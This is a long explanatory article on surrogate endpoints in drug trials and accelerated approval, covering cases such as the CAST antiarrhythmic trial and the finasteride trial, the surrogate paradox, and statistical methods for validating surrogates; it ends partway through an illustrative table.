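# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval: replacing outcomes with cheaper measurements

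## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what does it save?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, or tumour shrinkage on a scan instead of length of life. Trials that use surrogates are usually shorter or need fewer patients, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve many drugs based on them. But a drug can change the measurement without changing the outcome, so the central question is when a drug's effect on the cheaper measurement predicts its effect on the outcome.

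### Trials and their endpoints

The standard test of a new drug is the randomised trial. Investigators assign patients by chance to the drug or to a control, which may be a placebo or the existing treatment, and compare the two groups. Without random assignment, people who take the drug may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the drug. The FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) lists patient selection, better imaging and better supportive care among the differences that can mislead investigators who compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial. Randomisation spreads such differences, including unknown ones, roughly evenly across both groups.

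Before the trial starts, the investigators also have to choose an endpoint, the precisely defined variable they will compare, and specify when and how they will measure it. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient "feels, functions or survives", a definition by Robert Temple of the FDA that Fleming and DeMets quote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996). Examples include death, loss of vision and a pain score that the patient fills in. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a biomarker as a measured indicator of normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment, and adds that it is not a measure of how anyone feels, functions or survives. Cholesterol level and the amount of virus in the blood are biomarkers.

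Doctors use most biomarkers to diagnose or monitor disease. A biomarker becomes a surrogate only when someone uses it in place of a clinical endpoint to judge a treatment. The more important half of Temple's definition, the second, is that researchers must expect the changes a therapy causes in the surrogate to reflect changes in the clinical endpoint. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the textbook case. Lowering high blood pressure brings no immediate benefit in physical functioning or quality of life, but trials have amply shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. The makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore need only show that it lowers blood pressure.

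### Survival, progression and response

Much of the argument over surrogates concerns cancer drugs and involves a few common measurements. One is overall survival, the time from entering a trial to death from any cause. If a patient enters in January 2020 and dies in January 2023, her overall survival is three years, whether she dies of her cancer or in a road accident. The date of a death leaves little room for interpretation, and the FDA regards survival as the most reliable cancer endpoint.

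Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. If the same patient's scan had shown growth in October 2020, her progression-free survival would be nine months. It can be much shorter than overall survival. In a study of metastatic breast cancer that *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites, the median was 7.1 months for progression-free survival and 21.6 months for overall survival. Patients often go on to other drugs after their cancer grows, which makes it harder to compare deaths between the groups. Progression-free survival avoids this problem because it is measured only until the cancer grows. But doctors can only find growth when they scan, so unequal scanning schedules can produce a false difference between the groups. A doctor who knows which drug the patient takes may also let that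 influence how they read an unclear scan.

The tumour response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a predefined amount for a minimum time. The FDA considers shrinkage a direct effect of the treatment, whereas a tumour that stays the same size may just be growing slowly. Investigators can therefore measure response in a single group of patients, without a control group.

When a trial tracks whether and when an event happens, statisticians compare the groups with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event under treatment divided by the rate under control. A value below 1 favours the treatment. A large American trial tested whether finasteride, a hormone-blocking drug, could prevent prostate cancer. The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper, reported that 42 of 9,423 men on finasteride had died of prostate cancer, against 56 of 9,457 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.75, meaning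 the death rate was about a quarter lower on finasteride. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.50 to 1.12. Since that range includes 1, finasteride may have made no difference to these deaths.

### Where the saving comes from

That wide interval came from a trial with nearly 19,000 men in it. The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on how many events investigators observe, and only indirectly on how many people they enrol. For two groups of equal size, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a standard approximation is:

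events needed ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

Here ln HR is the natural logarithm of the true hazard ratio. Investigators need about 380 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75 and about 120 to detect 0.60. The number of patients they must enrol is the number of events divided by the share of patients who will have one before the trial ends. So a surrogate makes a trial shorter or smaller when its events happen earlier or to more people. It also does so when the drug has a larger effect on the surrogate than on the clinical endpoint, which the FDA says can be the case with progression-free survival.

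Using a surrogate endpoint can save years in trials of early breast cancer with high levels of the protein HER2. Many of these patients live for a long time after surgery and drug treatment, so it takes investigators years to observe enough deaths. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) drew on eight trials with 21,480 patients. About 72 months passed before 20% of patients had relapsed or died, and about 156 months before 20% had died. A trial of 1,000 such patients would therefore record its first 200 events after about six years if investigators counted both relapses and deaths, and after about thirteen years if they counted only deaths. Buyse and colleagues conclude that using relapse or death as the surrogate might halve the time to a trial's analysis. They also showed that, in this disease, a treatment's effect on relapse predicts its effect on survival.

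A surrogate endpoint reduced the number of patients needed for the finasteride trial. While the trial was under way, Fleming and DeMets wrote that a clinical endpoint (symptomatic disease or death) might require more than 50,000 men. The investigators instead counted prostate cancers confirmed by biopsy, and offered a biopsy after seven years to every man not already diagnosed. This cut the required sample about threefold, and they enrolled 18,882 men. The trial needed fewer men because biopsy-confirmed cancer was much more common than death from prostate cancer. *Long-Term Survival of Participants in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial* (Thompson, Goodman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the investigators found cancer in 1,147 of the 4,692 men they evaluated in the placebo group, or 24%. Only 0.6% of the placebo group had died of prostate cancer after a median of more than 18 years.

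Finasteride reduced the risk of prostate cancer, the trial's chosen endpoint, by 24.8%, but it is less clear how much this benefited the men. Fleming and DeMets had pointed out beforehand that about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer too small to cause symptoms, while fewer than 3% develop a fatal one, so a drug could prevent many positive biopsies without preventing any deaths. The finasteride group also had more high-grade cancers, which look more dangerous under the microscope (280 against 237 in the placebo group). Thompson and colleagues found no difference in survival, with 78.0% of the finasteride group and 78.2% of the placebo group alive after 15 years, but by then worry about the high-grade cancers had nearly ended the drug's use for prevention. Howard Parnes of the National Cancer Institute thought that even nearly 20 years of follow-up probably would not end the debate,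 because so few men in either group had died of the disease.

Ian Thompson, who led the trial, makes a fair reply in SWOG's *The Final Verdict on Finasteride* (2019). A diagnosis of prostate cancer often leads to surgery or radiation, which commonly cause impotence and incontinence, and a man who avoids the diagnosis avoids those as well. On that view, the biopsy result is closer to a benefit in itself than the word "surrogate" suggests. But it could not show whether the drug saves lives, and a sample sized for biopsy results was too small to settle that question.

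Both of these cases are favourable because the patients will mostly live for many years. Across cancer drugs generally, the saving is smaller. In *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019) examined the trials behind 188 cancer indications that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2017. For advanced cancers, the median trial took 33 months with overall survival or a patient-reported outcome as its endpoint, 31 months with progression-free survival and 25 months with response rate. These medians somewhat understate the saving, because the response trials recruited patients far more slowly. After adjusting for recruitment speed and the number of earlier treatments patients had received, Chen and colleagues estimated a saving of 11 months with progression-free survival and 19 months with response rate, from a baseline of 46 months. These remain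 estimates because sponsors, the companies that develop the drugs, do not choose endpoints at random. The trials differed more sharply in size, with a median of 136 patients in the response trials and 676 in the survival trials.

Among patients who had already been through two or more treatments, trials that measured response took no less time than trials that measured survival or a patient-reported outcome (26 months against 23, though there were only three of the latter). This makes sense because when most patients will die within a year or so, waiting for deaths adds little time. Surrogates save the most time in early disease and in prevention, where it also takes longest to check them against survival.

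Saving even 11 months is worth a lot to a company. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) puts the cost of each additional trial year at up to hundreds of millions of dollars in trial expenses and lost time under patent. It also cites a 2015 estimate that private research investment rises by 7–23% for each year cut from the delay before a drug reaches the market. If that is right, surrogates affect which drugs companies try to develop, and long-lasting diseases without a surrogate attract less investment.

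### Validated and reasonably likely surrogates

The savings are worthless if the surrogate misleads, so regulators classify surrogates by how much evidence supports them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group requires a validated surrogate to have a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. The standard example is blood pressure, for the prevention of stroke. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) add LDL cholesterol, for cardiovascular events. A reasonably likely surrogate has the rationale but lacks sufficient clinical data. One example is pathological complete response in breast cancer, meaning that pathologists find no remaining tumour in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. A complete response should predict a longer life, but trials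 have not yet shown that drugs which produce more complete responses also help patients live longer.

A surrogate validated in one context is not automatically valid for the next drug. Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics because large trials had measured both blood pressure and strokes. They would not accept it for a new class of drug, which might lower blood pressure just as well but cause harm in some other way.

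The two grades of surrogate lead to two kinds of approval. Regular approval, also called traditional approval, requires evidence of clinical benefit itself or of an effect on a surrogate known to predict it. Accelerated approval, which dates from a 1992 rule, is for drugs that treat serious conditions and generally offer something existing treatments do not. It lets the sponsor start selling a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, or on an intermediate clinical endpoint, which is a clinical outcome that investigators can measure before death or irreversible harm. The sponsor must then carry out confirmatory trials to verify the benefit. If the trials succeed, the FDA can convert the approval into a regular one. If they fail, or if the sponsor does not pursue them diligently, the FDA may withdraw approval for the drug or for the indication, meaning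 the particular disease and patient group. Accelerated approval gets drugs to patients years earlier, but some patients will take a drug that does not work.

On 4 September 2026 the FDA granted accelerated approval to camizestrant for an advanced form of breast cancer. In the trial, doctors switched patients to the drug as soon as a blood test detected a mutation that makes tumours resistant to the usual hormone treatment, before any scan showed growth. The FDA based its decision on how long patients then lived without their disease worsening. Nobody yet knows whether switching early helps patients more than switching when a scan shows growth, and the FDA has required further studies to find out.

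In cancer, a drug can be approved on an unproven surrogate without such a condition, because the same measurement can support either accelerated or regular approval. The FDA's guidance allows progression-free survival and response rate to support accelerated approval, to support regular approval, or to count as clinical benefit, depending on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, the drug's toxicity and the available alternatives. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes an analysis by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. Only a little over a quarter were accelerated, and most of the recent approvals on surrogates were regular ones, which don't carry the accelerated route's duty to check the benefit afterwards.

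## How can a treatment improve the surrogate and still fail or harm patients?

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involves drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart and that patients may not notice. People with ventricular arrhythmias are almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications, often suddenly, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats effectively, and that the FDA approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans took them each year, although no trial had tested whether they reduced deaths.

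### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was that test. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats subsided. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that the trial had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989, and that the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to receive the drug or a placebo. This made CAST an unusually fair test of the surrogate, because if the drugs did not save lives, nobody could blame a failure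 to suppress the arrhythmia.

The investigators had set a statistical boundary for stopping early if the drugs proved beneficial. They had also set an advisory boundary for harm, as DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. In April 1989 they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

The final figures, which appear in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, cover 1,498 patients over an average of ten months. Of these, 755 took a drug (432 encainide and 323 flecainide) and 743 took a placebo. There were 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, which gives a relative risk of:

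(63 ÷ 755) ÷ (26 ÷ 743) = 8.3% ÷ 3.5% ≈ 2.4

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent (43 deaths with the drugs, 16 without them). Other cardiac causes killed 17 patients against 5, mostly through shock after another heart attack. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for warning signs would have seen none. When the investigators published these figures in 1991, they still did not know how the drugs had killed people.

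Nobody knows the total number of deaths either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats Thomas Moore's estimate that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. If 200,000 people a year, the peak rate of use, had all faced the added risk seen in CAST, the drugs would have caused nearly 10,000 deaths a year. Reaching Moore's figure would take about five years at that rate, so it seems too high for flecainide alone, but even a fraction of that many deaths would be a disaster.

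Moricizine had not contributed to the excess deaths, so the investigators kept testing it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they also changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. This second part of the trial also ended early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. Older drugs had a similar record. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors used to keep the heart in a normal rhythm after treating atrial fibrillation. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of the others, but 2.9% of the quinidine patients had died, compared with 0.8% of the others.

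### Four routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail, depending on how the disease, the drug, the surrogate and the clinical endpoint affect one another.

Sometimes the surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have a low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, point out that raising the mother's count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would not protect the baby. The amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the infection, and interleukin-2 would not reduce it. They raise the same doubt about tumour shrinkage. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than other patients, but perhaps only because stronger patients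 are more likely both to respond to treatment and to survive.

The interleukin-2 case is a thought experiment, but CD4 counts have misled researchers in real trials. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms started the drug zidovudine either immediately or once symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, yet 175 people in that group had their disease progress or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group. There were 95 deaths with immediate treatment and 76 with deferred treatment. Fleming and DeMets looked at 16 large AIDS trials and found that CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not, so a better CD4 count was very little help in judging whether a drug worked.

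A disease may also harm patients through several pathways, while the drug affects only the one that involves the surrogate. A Swedish trial compared two whooping-cough vaccines with a control. The SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measurements, so a trial that measured only those antibodies would have favoured it. But it reduced cases by only 58%, while the Aventis Pasteur vaccine reduced them by 85%. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine probably worked better because it contained additional components of the bacterium, which triggered immune responses that the two measurements did not cover.

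Even when a drug acts on the main path, its effect may be too small, too brief or too late. In a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, adding leucovorin to the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil raised the tumour response rate from 11% to 23% but hardly changed survival (relative risk 0.97). Fleming and DeMets suggest that too few of the responses were complete or lasting, and that the treatment's toxicity may have cancelled some of the benefit. Timing seems to have mattered for reteplase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. An hour after treatment, it had restored full blood flow in 51% of patients, against 37% for the older drug alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, against 7.22% on alteplase. When researchers rechecked the earlier data, they found that reteplase had been behind at 30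 minutes, with 27% against 39%.

The opposite error occurs when a drug works in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, dangerous infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon-gamma to restore the killing, and first planned a short trial that could measure only this effect. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to last long enough to count serious infections. Interferon-gamma reduced these by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Under the original plan, the researchers would probably have abandoned a drug that works. A short trial could also have led researchers to reject tight control of blood sugar in diabetes. In a trial of 1,441 patients, tiny blood-filled bulges in the vessels of the retina at first seemed to get worse under tight control,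 but over the longer term the patients lost less of their sight.

Finally, the drug may have effects unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most plausible explanation in most cases. Such effects are also the hardest to foresee, because learning more about the disease does not reveal them.

Women lose bone after menopause, and less dense bones break more easily, so many doctors prescribed sodium fluoride to build bone, though the FDA had not approved it for this. A four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis found that fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

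Two drugs for heart failure had a similar history. Milrinone makes the heart contract more forcefully, and early studies showed that it improved the heart's output and let patients exercise for longer. Because the FDA worried about the long-term effects of such drugs, researchers ran a trial in 1,088 patients with severe heart failure. In that trial, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo. Flosequinan widens the blood vessels, which reduces the heart's workload. The FDA approved it for patients who could not tolerate or did not respond to other drugs, on condition that the manufacturer complete a trial measuring deaths. Patients on flosequinan in that trial had a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

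In heart failure, though, better exercise tolerance is a benefit in itself as well as a surrogate. A patient who can climb the stairs again might accept a somewhat higher risk of death in exchange. Fleming and DeMets grant this, but reply that patients and doctors cannot weigh the benefit against the risk without knowing how large the risk is, and that only long trials can measure it. The smaller, shorter trials that surrogates allow collect less evidence about safety, so they are less able to detect harms that the surrogate does not capture.

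The four routes are hard to tell apart in practice. Fleming and DeMets call their own classification of past failures speculative, and for most of the drugs they mark more than one route as plausible. The CAST results could fit several of the routes.

### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment worsens the outcome even though it improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. The 2007 paper *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can arise even when a surrogate meets the formal criteria statisticians used at the time.

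Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients with an arrhythmia from 80% to 20%. Patients with the arrhythmia have an 8% risk of death, and patients without it have a 2% risk. Without the drug, mortality is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%. With the drug, it should fall to 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%. But if the drug is also toxic and adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, mortality rises to 8.2%.

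| | Risk with arrhythmia | Risk without arrhythmia | Share with arrhythmia | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 8% | 2% | 80% | 6.8% |
| Drug, as predicted | 8% | 2% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Drug, with toxic effect | 13% | 7% | 20% | 8.2% |

The drug now kills 14 more patients in every thousand than no treatment would. Suppressing the arrhythmia can lower mortality by only 3.6 percentage points, so any toxic effect larger than that would make the drug harmful overall. The surrogate still predicts death among treated patients, since 13% of those with arrhythmia die, compared with 7% of those without. A doctor who saw only these patients would notice that those whose arrhythmia had gone were doing better, and might well credit the drug.

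Patients with kidney failure are often anaemic, and the drug Epogen raises their haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Fleming and Powers describe a trial that compared a high and a standard dose in 1,233 patients. Across both groups, the risk of death was about 30% lower for each 10-point rise in haematocrit. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Fleming and Powers believe it did so partly by causing blood clots.

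### Confounding as a second cause

A drug that isn't toxic can improve the surrogate and still fail to help patients if something else causes both the bad surrogate and the bad outcome, which statisticians call confounding. In the invented example, suppose that the arrhythmia is harmless and that damaged heart muscle causes both the arrhythmia and the extra deaths. The drug stops most of the arrhythmias but leaves the heart muscle damaged, so mortality stays at 6.8% instead of falling to 3.2%.

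Randomisation does not solve this problem. Investigators randomise the drug but not the arrhythmia, which they measure after treatment begins. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that the surrogate and the outcome can therefore share a hidden cause even in a perfectly randomised trial. They add that a drug may improve the surrogate in some patients while the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

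Yin and colleagues give a numerical example, again with an antiarrhythmic drug, in which this mismatch alone causes deaths. A vulnerable 30% of patients survive 98% of the time if their arrhythmia is controlled and never if it is not. The other 70% survive 99% of the time with control and 98% without. The drug raises the share of patients with a controlled arrhythmia from 2% to 99% in the larger group but lowers it from 98% to 79% in the vulnerable group. On average, the drug controls the arrhythmia in 62 more patients per hundred, and control improves survival by 30 percentage points. Yet for every thousand patients treated, the drug prevents about 7 deaths in the larger group and causes about 56 in the vulnerable group. Overall survival falls by 4.9 percentage points, although the drug does nothing except change the heart rhythm.

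The numbers are extreme, and real patients do not fall into two such neat groups. But the example shows that a drug can fail to help even when both averages are favorable.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

In 2013 the statistician Tyler VanderWeele set out conditions that would rule the paradox out, along with three questions that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends for judging a surrogate in practice. They ask whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a path outside the surrogate, whether confounding might explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate is safer to use. But the answers depend on judgement, and before CAST many cardiologists would presumably have answered "probably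 not" to all three.

Statisticians have since worked with conditions that they can check more directly. Let S be the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 stand for the drug and the control. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are enough:

- Within each group, P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s. Patients with a better surrogate have a better chance of a good outcome.
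- P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. The drug shifts the whole range of surrogate values upward, or at least never downward.
- P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the drug do at least as well as those on the control.

We can see why this works by giving more weight to control patients with high surrogate values, until the control group's values match the drug group's. This improves the control group's average outcome, because patients with high values do better. Drug patients do at least as well as control patients with the same values, so the drug group as a whole cannot do worse than the original control group.

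Both harmful drugs in the examples violate the last condition. Among patients without arrhythmia, 7% die on the toxic drug and 2% on no drug. In the example from Yin and colleagues, about 97% of patients whose arrhythmia persists survive in the control group, compared with about 10% on the drug, because most of the patients whose arrhythmia the drug fails to control are the vulnerable ones. The drug that fails to repair damaged hearts also violates the condition, although it harms nobody. Among patients without arrhythmia, 6.5% die on that drug and 2% without it, only because patients with damaged hearts have joined the arrhythmia-free group. A violation therefore suggests harm but does not prove it.

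Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, identify a more serious limitation, which is that investigators who measure only the surrogate in a new trial can check that the drug improves it, but can't check either of the conditions that involve the outcome. For those they need an earlier trial that measured both, and they must assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome is the same in the new one. Hsiao and colleagues propose testing how wrong this assumption would have to be for the drug to be harmful. They distort the relationship from the earlier trial at random many times and count how often the new drug would be harmful. If only large distortions make it look harmful, the result is fairly safe. Investigators still have to decide how much distortion is realistic, and an unforeseen toxic effect could change the relationship by more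 than they allowed for.

Yin and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions, but their test is very hard to pass. For a surrogate and an outcome that are each either good or bad, they calculate how strongly the surrogate must affect the outcome before the available data rule out the paradox. In their antiarrhythmic example, controlling the arrhythmia would have to improve survival by 37 percentage points, but it improves survival by only 30. They then applied the test to a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes, assuming that the treatment affects survival only through blood pressure. Normal blood pressure would have to raise ten-year survival by about 69 points, but they estimated the real effect at 1.35 points. Hardly any risk factor for a common disease could pass such a test, so failing it is weak evidence against blood pressure in particular,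 though it does show how little the surrogate data can prove by themselves.

A drug may help patients on average while harming some whose surrogate improved. No trial can count these patients directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) therefore derives only upper and lower bounds on the share of patients harmed. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score a surrogate by assuming the least favourable relationship they consider plausible between a patient's treated and untreated results. The score falls towards zero when the data are compatible with the surrogate indicating the wrong direction of treatment effect.

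### Blood pressure, cholesterol and the next drug class

Despite these failures, some surrogates have predicted benefit well. In a trial of 4,444 Scandinavian patients with angina or a previous heart attack, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths from all causes by 30%. There is much more evidence for blood pressure. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis, presented to an FDA advisory committee in 2005, of trials with 500,000 patients in total. The more a treatment lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced major cardiovascular events.

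The analysts checked the relationship separately for five drug classes, including the calcium channel blockers, which Fleming and DeMets had doubted in 1996. By 2012, Fleming counted blood pressure as a validated surrogate for multiple classes. It predicted the effect on strokes very well, but predicted the effect on heart attacks and overall mortality less well, and on heart failure poorly.

Cholesterol has a more uneven record. Before simvastatin, a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and various drugs found that the treatments had lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. The success of statins then encouraged researchers to trust cholesterol as a surrogate for a different class of drug. Torcetrapib, added to a statin, raised HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind)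 substantially and lowered LDL cholesterol further than the statin alone, but the investigators stopped the trial early because more patients were dying on the combination. One possible reason is that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which cholesterol measurements could not detect. DeMets warns that even within a single class, one drug's success does not guarantee the next's.

Treatments that lower blood sugar can have very different effects on patients' risk of death. Fleming and Powers accept HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, as a validated surrogate for damage to the small blood vessels in type 2 diabetes. Yet in one large trial, a strategy that lowered HbA1c by an additional percentage point increased deaths. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood sugar, and two years later a trial showed it reduced deaths from cardiovascular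 disease.

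## What evidence would show that a surrogate can replace the outcome?

Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials, in several drug classes, measured both blood pressure and strokes. Statisticians' first definition of a valid surrogate, however, required data from only one trial, which is often all that researchers have.

### The Prentice criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the clinical endpoint. Researchers check this with four criteria. Let Z be the treatment (drug or control), S the surrogate, Y the clinical endpoint, and f(Y | S) the distribution of Y among patients with a given value of S.

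- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The treatment changes the surrogate.
- f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y). The treatment changes the clinical endpoint.
- f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y). Patients with different surrogate values have different outcomes.
- f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S). Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. The toxic drug in the invented arrhythmia example fails this criterion because patients who take it are more likely to die than patients with the same heart rhythm who don't.

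Few real surrogates could meet the criteria. The Institute for Progress calls them too rigid, since most drugs do more than one thing in the body. The last criterion is also easier to meet with weak data, because it requires researchers to show that a difference is absent, and a small trial will often find no significant difference simply because it is small. The second criterion excludes any trial in which the drug improved the surrogate but left the outcome unchanged, even though those trials are among the most informative about whether a surrogate can mislead.

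Confounding is another difficulty, because randomisation does not make drug and control patients with the same surrogate value comparable. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) points out that adjusting for patients' other characteristics helps only if researchers know which ones matter, and for a poorly understood biomarker they usually don't.

Prentice's definition persuaded researchers that they needed formal evidence that a surrogate could replace the outcome. But Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suspects it also made them too pessimistic about whether any measurement could qualify.

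### The proportion of the effect explained

If a surrogate rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment, researchers can instead ask how much of it the surrogate captures. The proportion of treatment effect explained (PE) compares two estimates from the same trial:

PE = 1 − (β_S ÷ β)

Here β is the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint, and β_S is the effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate value. Suppose a drug lowers mortality by 4 percentage points overall, but by 1 point among patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is 1 − (1 ÷ 4), or 75%. Prentice's last criterion corresponds to 100%.

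Despite its name, the proportion explained can be below 0% or above 100%. The toxic arrhythmia drug raised mortality by 1.4 points overall and by 5 points among patients with the same heart rhythm, which gives 1 − (5 ÷ 1.4), or about −257%. If the toxic effect had been 1 point instead of 5, the drug would have lowered mortality by 2.6 points overall, and the proportion explained would have been 1 − (1 ÷ −2.6), or about 138%. Someone who saw only the 138% might think the surrogate was excellent, even though it had missed a lethal side effect.

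The estimate is also very imprecise. When a trial's result only just reaches statistical significance, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from about zero to twice the estimate. Dividing by such an uncertain number can produce a range that includes both a useless surrogate and a perfect one. Buyse and colleagues add that newer methods of causal inference can estimate the proportion, but only under untestable assumptions.

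Wolfson and Henn examine another approach, principal stratification, which avoids the confounding. It sorts patients by the two surrogate values they would have, one on the drug and one on the control. If the surrogate is good, the drug should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it would not change, and some effect in the others. But each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so researchers must guess the other value. This is easier if the surrogate is, say, the blood level of a substance that the body makes only from the drug, because every patient's level on the control would be zero. Researchers still do not know what level the control patients would have reached on the drug. Buyse wrote in 2011 that the approach was elegant but had not yet led to convincing applications.

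### Comparing effects across trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published a method that uses many trials instead of one. Researchers first collect individual patient data from randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. If they have only one large trial, they can divide it into smaller units, such as countries.

Next, they estimate two treatment effects in each trial. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, the simplest model is:

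S_ij = μ_i + α_i Z_ij + ε_ij

Y_ij = ν_i + β_i Z_ij + η_ij

The terms μ_i and ν_i are the control group's averages, α_i is the drug's effect on the surrogate, and β_i is its effect on the clinical endpoint. The leftover terms, ε and η, are each patient's differences from their group's averages. Individual-level surrogacy means that ε and η are strongly correlated, so patients who do better on the surrogate also tend to do better on the clinical endpoint.

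The last step is to compare α_i with β_i across the trials. If the drugs that had larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy. Its usual measure is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in β that α explains:

R² = Cov(α, β)² ÷ [Var(α) × Var(β)]

Five invented cancer trials illustrate this. Each effect is the negative natural logarithm of the hazard ratio, so zero means no effect and a larger number means a larger benefit.

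| Trial | Hazard ratio, progression | Effect on progression (α) | Hazard ratio, death | Effect on survival (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
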